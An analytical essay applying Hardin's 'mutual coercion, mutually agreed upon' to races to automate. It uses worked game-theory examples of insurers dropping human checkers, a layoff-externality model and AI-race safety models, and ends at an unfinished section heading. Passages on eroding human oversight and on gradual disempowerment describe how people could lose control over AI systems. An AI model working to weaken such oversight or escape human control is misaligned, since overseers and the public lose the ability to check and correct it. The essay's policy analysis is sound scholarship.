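# Mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon, as a remedy for races to automate

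## Races to automate and Hardin's remedy

In a race to automate, each of several firms or states replaces human work or decisions with AI faster than all of them would choose together, because holding back alone would put it at a disadvantage. One proposed remedy is "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". The American ecologist Garrett Hardin used the phrase in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968) for enforced limits, such as laws, taxes or fines, that the people under them have agreed to. Hardin was writing about population growth, and the idea of escaping a ruinous contest by submitting together to a power that can punish goes back at least to Thomas Hobbes in the seventeenth century. Arguments about AI now follow the same reasoning, often without citing Hardin or Hobbes.

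An insurer might let an AI system decide claims and employ forty people who read the files and can overturn refusals. A rival dismisses its own checkers, settles claims in minutes and cuts its premiums. Customers notice the lower price and the speed but not the extra wrongful refusals, at least until they receive one, so they move to the rival. The first insurer's managers may think that human checking is right, and even that the whole industry would do better if everybody kept it, but still conclude that they would lose too many customers if they were the only ones to keep it.

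Employers who buy AI describe their position this way. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the frontier labs that build the most capable AI models, called for "pacing", which means slowing the advance of AI capabilities without stopping it. Dunham (2026), in *AI's slowdown fight isn't just tech's problem, it's every employer's*, asked Anna Tavis, who chairs the human capital management department at New York University's School of Professional Studies, about the idea. Tavis was more interested in the far larger number of companies that only deploy these tools. She said that none of them wants to freeze deployment on its own, which would be "basically surrender", and that only government can regulate everyone at the same time.

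That is one expert's judgement. Measurements of how human checking changes when AI speeds up the work come mostly from software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm whose management had ordered them to double their output with AI. Output, counted in pull requests (proposed changes to the code), doubled. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. The human reviewers did not get faster, and the firm kept pace by letting more changes skip human review. However, the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so some of the lost reviews may have added very little protection, though reversals only reflect faults that somebody noticed.

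Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. Of those who answered the question, 41% felt pressure to review faster at least half the time, and 35% reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to at least that often. One reviewer said that code authors in a rush "want an approval, they don't want a review".

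Both studies looked inside single firms, and the pressure they recorded came from managers, colleagues and the volume of code. Neither shows that rivals caused it. Newman and colleagues' survey of the debate does include a suggestive contrast. StrongDM, a software company, instructs its AI agents that people must not review code, while OWASP, a security non-profit, and Debian, a volunteer project that maintains a free operating system, require human review of every change. Neither OWASP nor Debian has customers to lose. Three cases are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the insurer's story.

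Human oversight, which is at stake in these examples, means having people with the knowledge, time and authority to check, correct or stop what an AI system does. The claims handler exercises it when they understand the file, have an hour to read it and are allowed to overturn the refusal. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines oversight only by its acts (monitoring, validating, intervening, overriding) and argues that the presence of an overseer does not make oversight reliable. Someone who must approve every step an AI agent takes soon stops reading its proposals, and long reliance on automation erodes the skill needed for checking. The insurer can therefore keep all forty checkers and still lose its human oversight by tripling the number of files each one handles.

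### The sums and the games

Suppose there are ten such insurers, and each saves 1 million a year by dropping its checkers. The extra mistakes of each insurer that does so cost the trade 3 million, in lawsuits and in customers who give up on insurance altogether, and this cost falls evenly on all ten. (Claimants lose too, but their losses are not counted yet.) An insurer that drops its checkers gains 1 million and bears 0.3 million of the damage, so it comes out 0.7 million ahead whatever the other nine do. But if all ten drop their checkers, each saves 1 million and bears 3 million in damage, which leaves it 2 million a year worse off than at the start.

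This is a commons problem, in which each user gets the full gain from using more of something shared while the harm spreads over all users. The insurers are using up the public's trust in insurance. Each insurer's decision costs the other nine 2.7 million, which is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on others and that the person causing it does not count. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) find an externality in layoffs, since a firm that replaces workers with AI keeps the whole saving and bears only a fraction of the fall in spending. A single insurer that dropped its checkers while the other nine kept theirs would be a free rider, someone who enjoys the others' restraint without sharing its cost.

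Game theorists call the insurers' trap a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating whatever the others do, but all do better if none cheats than if all do. The name comes from a story, retold in Steven Kuhn's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1997), in which a prosecutor makes separate offers to two bank robbers. Each does better by confessing, whether or not the other confesses, but both are worse off if both confess than if both stay silent. Confessing is a dominant strategy, a choice that is best for a player whatever the others choose, and so is dropping the checkers for the insurers.

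An assurance game can look much the same from outside. In it each player prefers to hold back provided the others do, so that trust is enough. The usual illustration, as in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, has two hunters who set out after a stag and lose track of each other. Neither can take a stag alone, and either can take a hare alone. Each would rather share the stag, so neither has any wish to cheat, but a hunter who doubts the other will settle for the hare. For one firm facing one rival, the outcomes rank like this:

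| What the two firms do | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game (stag hunt) |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep human checkers | second best | best |
| This firm drops them, the rival keeps them | best | second best |
| Both drop them | third best | second best |
| This firm keeps them, the rival drops them | worst | worst |

The case for coercion depends largely on whether firms are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. In an assurance game, a firm that is certain its rival is keeping its checkers will keep its own. In a prisoner's dilemma, it will cut them even with that certainty unless a penalty deters it.

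Tavis described employers as being in a prisoner's dilemma. The heads of the frontier labs have talked as if they were in an assurance game. By Dunham's account, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all voiced support for Amodei's essay within hours. Their support is weak evidence that they are in an assurance game, because a company that meant to cheat would voice support too. Doing so requires no sacrifice, and a rival who believes it may slow down.

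### Hardin's argument

Hardin imagined a herdsman deciding whether to put one more animal on a pasture open to all. He receives all the proceeds when he sells it, so his gain is nearly +1. The animal also adds to the overgrazing, but all the herdsmen share that loss, so he bears only a fraction of −1. Each herdsman therefore keeps adding animals until the pasture fails. The Oxford economist William Forster Lloyd had observed in 1833 that a man who overstocks his own field takes the extra grass from his own cattle, while on a common he takes most of it from other people's.

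The figures are simplified. If ten herdsmen share the damage equally, an extra animal worth 1 to its owner that does 1 of damage to the pasture leaves the owner 0.9 ahead and the other nine together 0.9 behind, so the village breaks even. Ruin requires each extra animal to destroy more than it is worth, which happens only once the herd is larger than the land can support.

Kuhn, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, concludes that Hardin's pasture is only a "mild" prisoner's dilemma. A few cows do almost no harm, so the herdsmen as a group do best with some cattle on the land, well short of everyone abstaining. The temptation to cheat also grows as more herdsmen hold back, because the better grass benefits whoever grazes on it. Both points apply to AI. Requiring people to check every automated decision, however trivial, would be safe but wasteful, like an empty pasture. And if most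 firms obeyed a rule, breaking it could become more profitable for the rest, so early success would be no reason to relax the penalties.

Hardin thought asking people to hold back was useless or worse. When an appeal to conscience asks people to have smaller families, those who heed it have fewer children than those who ignore it. If children pick up their parents' attitude, by inheritance or upbringing, each generation contains fewer people who will respond to the appeal. Hardin also thought any such appeal carried two messages. The open one is that others will condemn you if you refuse, and the private one is that they will take you for a simpleton if you comply while they carry on. Taxes are his plainest example. Nobody enjoys paying them, but people accept compulsory ones because "voluntary taxes would favor the conscienceless". Among firms, this selection can happen within a year. The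 insurer that heeds an appeal to keep its checkers loses customers to those that ignore it, so the appeal moves business towards the least scrupulous firms.

Hardin's idea of coercion did not require prohibition, though he thought a flat ban suited bank robbery. To limit shoppers' use of parking space, a city installs meters for short stays and fines drivers for longer ones. It does not forbid anyone to park all day, but makes doing so increasingly expensive. Hardin called these "carefully biased options". He granted that an advertising man might call this persuasion, but preferred the word "coercion" because it was more candid.

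Economists have a precise version of the meter, the corrective or Pigouvian tax, which is a charge equal to the harm an act does to others. Each of the ten insurers would be charged 2.7 million a year for dropping the checkers. An insurer that would save 1 million by dropping them would pay 3 million in tax and its own share of the damage, so it would keep its staff. An insurer that would save 4 million would drop them and still be 1 million ahead, which is also the net gain to everyone together, since the total damage is 3 million. The tax stops automation that costs more than it saves and allows the rest. But nobody knows the real figure for any real trade, and a tax set far from it could block worthwhile automation or allow the harmful kind.

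Hardin admitted that all such arrangements take away freedom, and he did not regret the freedom that would-be robbers lose. But he also claimed that mankind became freer when people agreed to pass laws against robbery. He thought that people trapped by the logic of the commons are free only to bring on universal ruin, and that once they accept mutual coercion they are free to pursue other goals. He only asserted this, in a few sentences of the essay.

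### What the phrase claims

The only coercion Hardin recommended was the kind "mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected". His formula contains three claims, and a person can hold any one of them without the others.

The word "coercion" implies that limits need enforcement. Hardin wanted a binding rule, with a penalty for breaking it, rather than a promise or a guideline. But if the race is really an assurance game, a promise that rivals can verify may be enough. Enforcement also doesn't have to come from a ministry. The political economist Elinor Ostrom later documented communities that governed shared resources under rules they made and policed themselves. Hardin eventually said that he should have written about the tragedy of the *unmanaged* commons.

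Hardin's requirement that people agree to the limits is more about justice than effect, since a dictator's parking meters would clear the kerb just as well. He asked for agreement by a majority of the people affected, not all of them, so his rules will bind some who did not agree. What the ten insurers do about their checkers also affects the checkers themselves and the claimants the insurers refuse, so an agreement among the insurers alone could fail Hardin's test even if all ten signed it.

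Finally, "mutual" means that the limits bind those who agree to them. Ten established insurers might lobby for a law requiring every new insurer to employ human checkers for its first ten years. The law would carry penalties and have the support of the whole existing trade, but it would bind only future competitors. A joint pledge by the ten to keep their own checkers, with no penalty for breaking it, would be mutual but not coercive.

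### From population to AI

As Kuhn points out, much of Hardin's essay argues for limiting by force how many children people may have. The pasture takes up only a short passage. Population control is a poor example of mutually agreed coercion, since governments that coerced parents in the following decades, including India's in the mid-1970s, seldom asked the people affected. The essay does not mention AI, so applying Hardin's phrase to AI is an analogy, which fits in some places better than in others.

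A race to automate fits best with what Hardin wrote about pollution. Polluters put sewage or fumes into the commons because each one's share of the damage costs it less than cleaning up. Private property can prevent overgrazing, since each owner of a divided pasture bears the whole cost of overstocking their land. Nobody can readily fence the air, so Hardin's remedy for pollution is "coercive laws or taxing devices". An insurer's bad automated decisions are like pollution because they harm a reputation that the whole trade shares, and no insurer can separate its own reputation from the rest.

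Hardin's argument fits automation less well on the question of limits. A herdsman can see when the grass is running out, but no one has measured the point at which a trade has handed too many decisions to AI. The steady reversal rate that He and colleagues found suggests that this point may be further off than people who value human checking suppose. Hardin also leaves out customers. In his account, overgrazing harms the other herdsmen and benefits only the man who adds a cow. An insurer that cuts its staff and then its premiums takes business from its rivals, but it also passes part of the saving to its policyholders, who might reasonably object if all ten insurers agreed to stop.

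## Why each firm automates more than all would choose

Each of the ten insurers either kept all its checkers or dropped them all. Most firms can instead hand some tasks to AI and leave the rest to people. *The AI Layoff Trap* models how much each firm automates and how much would be best for all the firms together. It covers jobs but not human oversight. In the model, firms harm one another because workers are also customers, and people who lose their wages buy less.

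### The rate each firm picks

Suppose N firms of the same size sell the same product. A person does a task for a wage w and AI does it for a lower cost c, so a firm saves s = w − c on each task it automates. Firms start with the tasks that are easiest to integrate, and the constant k measures how steeply the difficulty rises with each further task. A firm that automates a share a of its tasks pays an integration cost of ka²/2 per task, averaged over all its tasks, automated or not.

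Workers spend a share λ of their income on what these firms sell. A worker who loses a job recovers a share η of the old wage w, from a new job or benefits. Each automated task therefore reduces the combined sales of all N firms by ℓ = λ(1 − η)w. The firms charge the same price and split sales equally, so the firm that automated the task loses only ℓ/N.

A firm deciding whether to automate one more task compares the saving, s, with its own lost sales, ℓ/N, plus the cost of integrating the task, which is ka when the firm's automation rate is a. It automates until the two are equal, at a = (s − ℓ/N)/k. If the owners of all the firms chose one rate together, they would count the whole loss, ℓ, and stop at (s − ℓ)/k. The gap between the two rates is ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k. A firm's best rate, (s − ℓ/N)/k, does not depend on what its rivals do, so it is a dominant strategy.

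Suppose there are seven firms, a wage of 1 and an AI cost of 0.3, with λ = 0.5, η = 0.3 and k = 1. Automating a task saves a firm 0.7 and reduces total sales by λ(1 − η) = 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, of which that firm bears 0.05. Each firm automates 65% of its tasks, though all seven would earn more if they all stopped at 35%.

A firm's profit per task-position, compared with a world in which nobody automates, is the saving on its own automated tasks, minus ℓ times the average rate across all seven firms, minus its integration cost. When everyone automates 65%, that is 0.455 − 0.2275 − 0.211, or about 0.016. The other cases follow in the same way:

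| What the seven firms do | Gain per task-position for the firm in question | Gain for each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| One automates 65%, six hold at 35% | 0.106 | 0.046 |
| All hold at 35% | 0.061 | 0.061 |
| All automate 65% | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| One holds at 35%, six automate 65% | −0.029 | 0.031 |

The middle column is ranked as in a prisoner's dilemma. Going from 35% to 65% adds 0.045 to a firm's profit whether the other six hold back or not. It also takes 0.015 from each of the six, or 0.09 altogether, which is twice what the firm gains.

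The 35% rate is best for the firms' profits, but not for workers. Counting what displaced workers recover, workers as a group keep 75.5% of their old income at that rate and 54.5% when the firms race. They would keep all of it if nobody automated. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas use profits alone as their main yardstick to show that even owners with no concern for their staff have a reason to want a limit. They also calculate the rate that a planner would choose if the planner cared about workers' income as well as profits. With the figures above, a planner who gave workers a third of the weight and owners two thirds would allow no automation at all.

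### Pacts, transfers and a tax

Suppose four of the seven firms sign a pact and choose the automation rate that earns the four of them the most. Together they bear four sevenths of the sales their automation destroys, or 0.20 per task, so they automate at a rate of 50%. That leaves half the original gap of 30 points. The three outsiders stay at 65%, because each firm's best rate doesn't depend on the rates the others choose.

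Each member of the pact now gains about 0.028, up from 0.016, but the outsiders gain 0.046 by free riding on it. If one member leaves and the remaining three relax to 55%, their new best joint rate, the leaver gets 0.031, more than it got as a member. Members also gain by leaving any other pact of more than three firms, including one of all seven. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add that rivals cannot see how much of its work a firm has automated, so members could also cheat without leaving.

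A universal basic income, an equal payment to everybody whether they work or not, would not change the firms' choice. It would raise each firm's sales by the same amount however many people the firm had dismissed, so the firm would gain just as much by moving up to 65%. It would still give displaced workers something to live on. A tax on profits fails for a similar reason. If the government takes 40% of all profits, the extra profit from moving up to 65% shrinks from 0.045 to 0.027, but the move still raises the firm's profit.

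Payments that go only to people who have lost their jobs are different, because they raise η. If displaced workers recovered 60% of their wages, the gap would fall from 30 points to 17. It would narrow because the rate that is best for joint profits would rise to 50%, even though firms would automate slightly more than before, about 67%. The payments would therefore be a poor remedy for anyone whose goal is fewer layoffs.

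A tax on each automated task does change each firm's choice. The firm already bears 0.05 of the 0.35 in sales lost per task, so the corrective tax is the other 0.30. That cuts the saving from 0.7 to 0.4, and each firm chooses to stop at 35%. The tax doesn't have to be exact, since the lost profit grows with the square of the gap between the firms' automation rate and 35%. Half the tax would bring firms down to 50% and, if the government returned the revenue to them, recover three quarters of the lost profit.

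A remedy meant to rest on agreement depends heavily on where the tax revenue goes. At 35% automation, each firm would pay 0.105 in tax per task-position. With no rebate, it would end up with −0.044, worse than the 0.016 it gets from racing. With an equal rebate that doesn't depend on its own automation, it would get the full 0.061. So firms that understood their position perfectly might still oppose the tax unless they received the revenue, and displaced workers have at least as good a claim to it.

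More competition makes the race worse because each firm bears a smaller part of the damage. A monopolist would automate 35% of its tasks, two firms would each automate 52.5%, and the gap keeps growing as more firms enter. Better AI makes the race worse too. If an automated task also yields more output than a human one, each firm automates more to take customers from its rivals. When they all do this, market shares stay the same, but the extra automation remains, and a tax of 0.30 is then too small.

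### How far to believe it

The values of λ, η and k are illustrative. If k were 2, the gap would be 15 points. Of the three, η matters most because it determines whether firms automate too much or too little. Where displaced workers soon find better-paid jobs, η is above 1, and each firm's automation creates customers for its rivals. At η = 1.3, the seven firms would automate 72% of their tasks, although 85% would maximize their joint profits, and the right policy would be to subsidize automation. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this case is unlikely, citing research on earlier layoffs in which displaced workers had large and lasting losses of earnings.

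The case for the tax also disappears once AI is cheap enough and easy enough to install. Full automation gives the highest joint profit when s is at least k + ℓ. In the example, that would require a saving of 1.35 on a wage of 1, so even free AI would fall short while k stayed at 1. But if k fell to 0.35, every firm would automate everything, as all seven would have chosen together. If profits are the only concern, a tax on automation would then have nothing to correct. Workers would have lost most of their income, and for that stage the paper proposes a basic income funded by a tax on profits. Neither measure could slow a race to automate, but firms would no longer be automating more than they would jointly choose.

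Many economists would object to an earlier step in the argument, the claim that layoffs cost firms sales. Economic Forces' *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* (2026) criticised a similar scenario, published by the firm Citrini Research, in which layoffs and falling spending feed each other until the economy is in crisis. The post does not discuss the layoff model, but its criticism is relevant to the same step. Every dollar of output is income to somebody, so if wages shrink, owners receive the difference. They either spend it or save it, and the savings pay for investment such as data centres. Prices also fall when things get cheaper to make, and customers then buy more.

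Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas can account for owners' spending within their own sector. If owners spent half their profits on the seven firms' products, the gap would shrink only from 30 points to 26. But the objection concerns the whole economy. They concede that in an economy without frictions, interest rates would fall until somebody borrowed and spent the owners' extra savings. Demand would then move elsewhere, and there would be no efficiency reason for the tax. They believe the loss is real when interest rates are already near zero and cannot fall far enough, or when displaced workers cannot borrow to tide themselves over. The argument depends heavily on those two conditions, and the one-period model includes neither.

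Another limitation is that the seven firms produce the same quantity however much they automate, so lost spending shows up entirely as a lower price. Buyers gain from paying less, but a sum of profits and wages leaves out that gain. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) lets output vary. In its model, AI systems apply for jobs alongside people, and firms decide how many positions to keep open. Cheaper AI makes firms expand, which keeps people employed. Extra unemployment is 7.2 percentage points when customers respond weakly to lower prices and almost zero when they respond strongly.

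The evidence from 2026 doesn't yet show demand falling. According to *The Human Utility Factor* (2026), AI became the leading stated cause of announced US layoffs in March, while the firms making the cuts reported record revenues. The stated cause may be an excuse, and revenues can grow for reasons unrelated to layoffs. Still, record revenues don't fit well with Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's layoff model, in which automation lowers every firm's sales, including those of the firm that automates. They say the telling sign would be profits falling during mass layoffs, because ordinary competitive models predict that a cheaper technology raises profits. They accept that displacement hasn't yet been large enough for this to show.

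### Races that wear away safety and oversight

Older models of AI races are about safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. The "enmity", e, measures how much a team minds a rival's success. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

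If a team cuts its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth its safety level times e. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut only adds risk. The gain and loss are equal when safety is µ/(en), so each team chooses that level, or full safety if µ/(en) exceeds 1. These choices form a Nash equilibrium, meaning no team gains by changing its choice alone.

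With µ = 1, two teams that are complete enemies settle at a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Five such teams settle at 0.2, and the chance is 80%. But two teams with an enmity of only 0.5 take full precautions without any agreement. If the two complete enemies know how capable they are, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, since a team that knows it is behind, or that a rival is close, has more reason to take risks. This weighs against the hope that openness will build trust, though the model covers only openness about capabilities, and openness about precautions might work differently.

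Unlike the layoff model, this one has no dominant strategy, because a team's best safety level depends on its rival's. For two complete enemies with µ = 1, the best level works out to about 0.33 if the rival takes no precautions and about 0.82 if the rival is fully careful. So a team would respond to a rival's restraint with a good deal of its own, but even if each side completely trusted the other's promise to be fully careful, both would still be tempted to take slightly fewer precautions than they had promised.

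Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, examined the problem for companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They argue that the ordinary incentives to make safe products, which come from customers, liability and regulation, are weaker for AI. Buyers cannot judge how safe a complex system is, so they cannot pay more for a safer one. Some of the harm also falls on people who never bought anything.

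Companies are more likely to hold back together if they trust one another, have much to gain from joint restraint, and have much to lose from a general race. It also helps if a company loses little by holding back alone and gains little by cheating. All of these factors except trust are differences between entries in a payoff table, so a policy can target them one at a time. For instance, liability for accidents makes cheating less profitable, and shared safety research reduces what a company loses by holding back.

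Askell and colleagues acknowledge that the race may be milder than they assume in their analysis. Being first is not always an advantage, because latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. The race may also be a long contest to stay ahead, with no finish line. A company would then still have a reason to hurry, but it could survive being second for a while.

The kind of game racers are in can depend on how much the danger matters to them. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two players choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. Choosing unsafe always earns a player more in that round, and two unsafe players earn 2 each, while two safe players earn 1 each. Because both players do better when both are unsafe, a single round is what game theorists call Deadlock, not a prisoner's dilemma.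 Over the whole race, though, unsafe development builds up a risk of losing everything. Two safe players can expect 59 each, and two unsafe players can expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of avoiding that loss. Both would do better being safe only if the risk exceeds about 13%, and only then do they have a reason to want a binding rule.

A firm that expects other people to bear the harm may stay in Deadlock. Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe this kind of harm in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper about how people could lose control of their societies without a sudden catastrophe. Economies and states have served people tolerably well partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. That need fades as AI takes over those roles. A government that raises its money from AI companies has less reason to please wage earners, and voters have less leverage to correct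 it. Competition pushes each firm and state in this direction, because those that keep people in charge fall behind.

Their argument is conceptual, and nobody knows how fast the process would be. But if it is right, the main victims are the public rather than the racing firms. The seven firms would all have gained by holding at 35%, so in principle they could have asked for a limit on themselves. Firms that are eroding human oversight at the public's expense may be content for every firm to continue, and then the public would have to demand a rule. States could be in a similar position for a while. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind a rival.

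Oversight can erode even in a firm with no competitors. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who found that as AI becomes more reliable, it becomes prohibitively expensive to give people an incentive to check it properly.

### If the race is an assurance game

*The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) starts from the same lost spending as the layoff model but arrives at a different game. Firms can keep a human team that works with AI, which means meeting a payroll whether business is good or bad, or they can dismiss part of the team and rent AI by the task. The crucial assumption is that a firm with a full team earns more from each extra customer, because people check the work, tailor it and take responsibility for it. The team is therefore worth its cost only when there are enough customers, and the number of customers depends on how many other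 firms are still paying wages.

In the central example, the market a firm serves is worth 2.61 times its payroll when every firm keeps its team. A full team earns the firm an extra 0.15 per unit of that market, which comes to 0.39 of payroll. If AI could replace 37.5% of the team, automating would save 0.375 of payroll, so the firm keeps its people. If every other firm has automated, the market has shrunk to 2.38 times payroll and the team's advantage to 0.357, which is less than the saving, so the firm automates. The tipping point comes when about 52% of firms keep their teams. A firm that expects more than that to keep theirs will keep its own without being forced to.

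This happens only in a narrow range. If AI can replace less than about 36% of a team, firms keep their teams whatever the others do, and above about 39% they automate whatever the others do, as in the layoff model. If wages also fall as jobs disappear, the range is even narrower. These figures are illustrative and loosely based on US professional services, and the range is a little wider under other assumptions. But if they are roughly right, a trade could pass through the assurance game quite quickly as AI improves, and a policy that relied on trust would have to be in place before it did.

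Intervention inside the range could be cheap. If every firm has already automated, a charge on automating firms of about 1.8% of a full payroll would make rebuilding a team worthwhile, and the government could drop the charge once more than 52% of firms had rebuilt their teams. By contrast, the tax in the layoff model is 30% of a wage for every automated task, and it has to stay for as long as displaced workers keep losing income. However, Banerjee and Wang show that if firms look ahead and fear that others will automate later, the support has to continue beyond the simple tipping point.

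Something similar may hold for races between labs or states. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the usual view that the race to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) is a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that racing raises the risk of catastrophe for the racer too, that the prize is smaller than people think, and that racing makes rivals more likely to race. If that is right, each side may prefer to hold back provided the other does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) goes further in its subtitle, which says that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. But a government that thinks a disaster is unlikely is still in a prisoner's dilemma or in Deadlock.

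In an assurance game, a penalty mainly reassures the players. Each stag hunter can trust the other to stay because both would be fined for leaving, and the fine might hardly ever be imposed. Credible promises could provide the same reassurance if firms could open their staffing and safety records to each other or to an inspector both trusted. For the same reason, a lab's statement that it would slow down if others did is more reassuring when outsiders can check it.

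Nobody can directly see which game a rival is playing, so governments may choose the wrong remedy. If they rely on promises and the race turns out to be a prisoner's dilemma, the promises fail, and the jobs and skills lost in the meantime are hard to rebuild. If they impose penalties and the race turns out to be an assurance game, they pay for inspectors who have little to do. The first mistake is harder to reverse, which favours a binding rule, provided that its limit is sensible. In the seven-firm example, a complete ban would give each firm zero gain, which is slightly worse for the firms than the race.

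## Why a binding rule can leave those it binds freer

Hardin claimed that people who accept mutual coercion become free to pursue other goals, but he did not argue for it. The argument he needed has five steps. For the ten insurers, it goes like this:

1. Each insurer would rather see all ten keep their human checkers than see all ten drop them.
2. An insurer that keeps its checkers while the others drop theirs loses by it.
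3. If the ten promise to keep their checkers and nobody penalises a broken promise, some will break it.
4. So each insurer has a reason to want a penalty for dropping checkers, even though the penalty would apply to it too.
5. A limit that someone has a reason to want does not wrong them.

If every step holds, a law that fines any insurer for dropping its checkers wrongs none of the ten and gives each of them something it could not get alone. The first three steps are factual claims that may hold in some trades but not in others. The fourth follows from them if enforcement costs less than the race. The fifth is a moral claim, and a person can accept the first four steps and still reject it.

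### Distrust and the need for a penalty

The second and third steps are much older than Hardin. In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes described people living with no power above them to keep order. They fight for gain, for reputation and out of distrust. Some would happily stay within modest bounds, but a neighbour who keeps gathering strength may overpower them, so their safest course is to strike first. Nobody plants a field that someone else may seize, so there is no industry, trade or learning. A race to automate is far milder, but it puts modest people in a similar position. An insurer content with its profits may still cut its checkers because it fears what a rival will do with lower costs.

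Hobbes's solution was for each person to give up the right to do whatever he thinks useful, on condition that the others give it up too. Nobody has a duty to go first. Someone who keeps his side of a bargain before any power can make the other party do the same "does but betray himself to his enemy". Without such a power, Hobbes thought, a promise is void as soon as either party reasonably suspects the other. Once a common power can punish them both, the suspicion is no longer reasonable and the promise binds. The penalty therefore restrains cheats and also gives honest people a duty they did not have before, because keeping their word no longer ruins them. Without it, covenants are "merely words", in the Early Modern Texts modernisation of Hobbes.

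Hobbes had a character he called the Foole raise the obvious objection by asking why anyone should keep a promise when breaking it pays. Hobbes replied that a cheat may get away with it by luck, but that nobody can survive alone, and no group will knowingly accept a member who thinks cheating is reasonable. The cheat can stay only as long as the others fail to notice, and it is unreasonable to rely on that.

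This reply works when cheating is easy to spot and expulsion is disastrous, but neither is true of automation. Rivals cannot see how much of its work a firm has handed to AI, and in the layoff model a firm that left a pact of four earned slightly more than it had as a member. The Foole's argument is therefore stronger for firms than for Hobbes's neighbours, which supports the third step. But a fine, too, deters only firms that expect an inspector to catch them.

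The third step fails in an assurance game, where each firm keeps its promise if it believes the others will. It may also fail among a few firms that deal with one another for years and can punish a cheat themselves.

### What the hockey players wanted

The best-known example of people wanting to be forced comes from the American economist Thomas Schelling. Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, quoted a 1969 *Newsweek* report on hockey players who still went without helmets soon after a blow from a stick injured the brain of the Boston player Teddy Green. Some thought a helmet would put them at a disadvantage, others feared ridicule, and the star Bobby Hull blamed vanity. One player admitted that going without was foolish, but said he did it because the others did. If the league forced them, he added, "we'd all wear them and nobody would mind". Green's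 teammate Don Awrey announced that he would wear a helmet from then on, whatever anybody said, but Schelling noted that television viewers in Boston could see that he didn't.

That is one anonymous player's opinion about the rest, and Schelling did not report a vote. The stronger claim, that players almost always favour a helmet rule in secret ballots, comes from the economist Robert Frank, in a column in the Taipei Times (2005). Later events fit the story only in part. By the time the National Hockey League required helmets, in 1979, most players had already chosen to wear them. The league exempted players who had already turned professional, so the rule applied mainly to newcomers. A few of the exempt players went bareheaded for years, so some players evidently did mind.

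Schelling asked how many people must hold back together to gain by it, even if everyone else carries on. In the seven-firm example, four firms that stopped at 35% automation while the other three went on to 65% would earn exactly what they earn when all seven race. Five firms that stopped would earn about twice as much, 0.031 per task-position instead of 0.016. A rule could therefore leave out two firms and still benefit the five it bound. But any one of the five could raise its gain to 0.076 by breaking the agreement, so a promise among them would be fragile.

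He also noticed that a rule can change what an act means. A player who chooses to wear a helmet may look timid, but nobody thinks that of a baseball player who wears the batting helmet his league requires. An insurer that keeps its checkers by choice may look slow to investors, but if the law required checkers, keeping them would reveal nothing about the firm. In such cases a rule punishes those who don't hold back and also reduces the harm to the reputation of those who do.

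Schelling was less sure of the first step, that everyone prefers general restraint, because people differ in how much they gain when others hold back. In one of his examples, the total benefit is greatest when everybody holds back, but the fifth of the population that gains least ends up worse off unless the rest share their gains. An insurer that sells only on price and has little reputation to protect might be in that fifth. Schelling also warned that people who need help escaping a dilemma may be racketeers enforcing a code of silence or conspirators organising a monopoly, in which case the public gains if they fail to cooperate. Even if all five steps hold for the firms, they don't show how a rule would affect everybody else.

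### Contests for position

Frank extended the helmet case to contests in which success means doing better than others. His main example, in *Should regulators care that we buy so many things* (2024), was safety at work. Parents want a good school for their children, which in practice means a better school than most. Better schools are in more expensive neighbourhoods, so a worker has a reason to take a riskier job for higher pay and bid more for a house. When all workers do this, house prices rise and half of all children still attend schools in the bottom half, so the workers have given up some safety for no gain.

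A safety law prevents that trade. On this view, it protects workers from a contest with one another, not from employers or their own ignorance. Frank argued that coal miners knew what black lung disease was. In 2001, he and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein estimated that accounting for such contests should raise the value US agencies put on saving a life from about $4 million to between $4.7 million and $7 million. That correction is modest, which implies that most of the benefit workers get for taking risks is real.

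A firm that automates to take customers from its rivals is in a contest of this kind. In the layoff model, better AI pushes every firm to automate more for the sake of market share, and market shares end up unchanged. But some gains from automating remain even when every firm does it. If software lets an insurer pay a valid claim in minutes, the customer is better off even if every other insurer does the same. The case for a limit weakens as the share of such gains grows.

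Critics say that such concerns are mostly envy, which the law should not indulge. Frank replied that relative position often decides whether people can get things they reasonably want, and that governments deter bank robbery without approving of greed. The reply is even stronger for firms, because an insurer undercut by a cheaper rival loses customers, not just status.

### Options and ends

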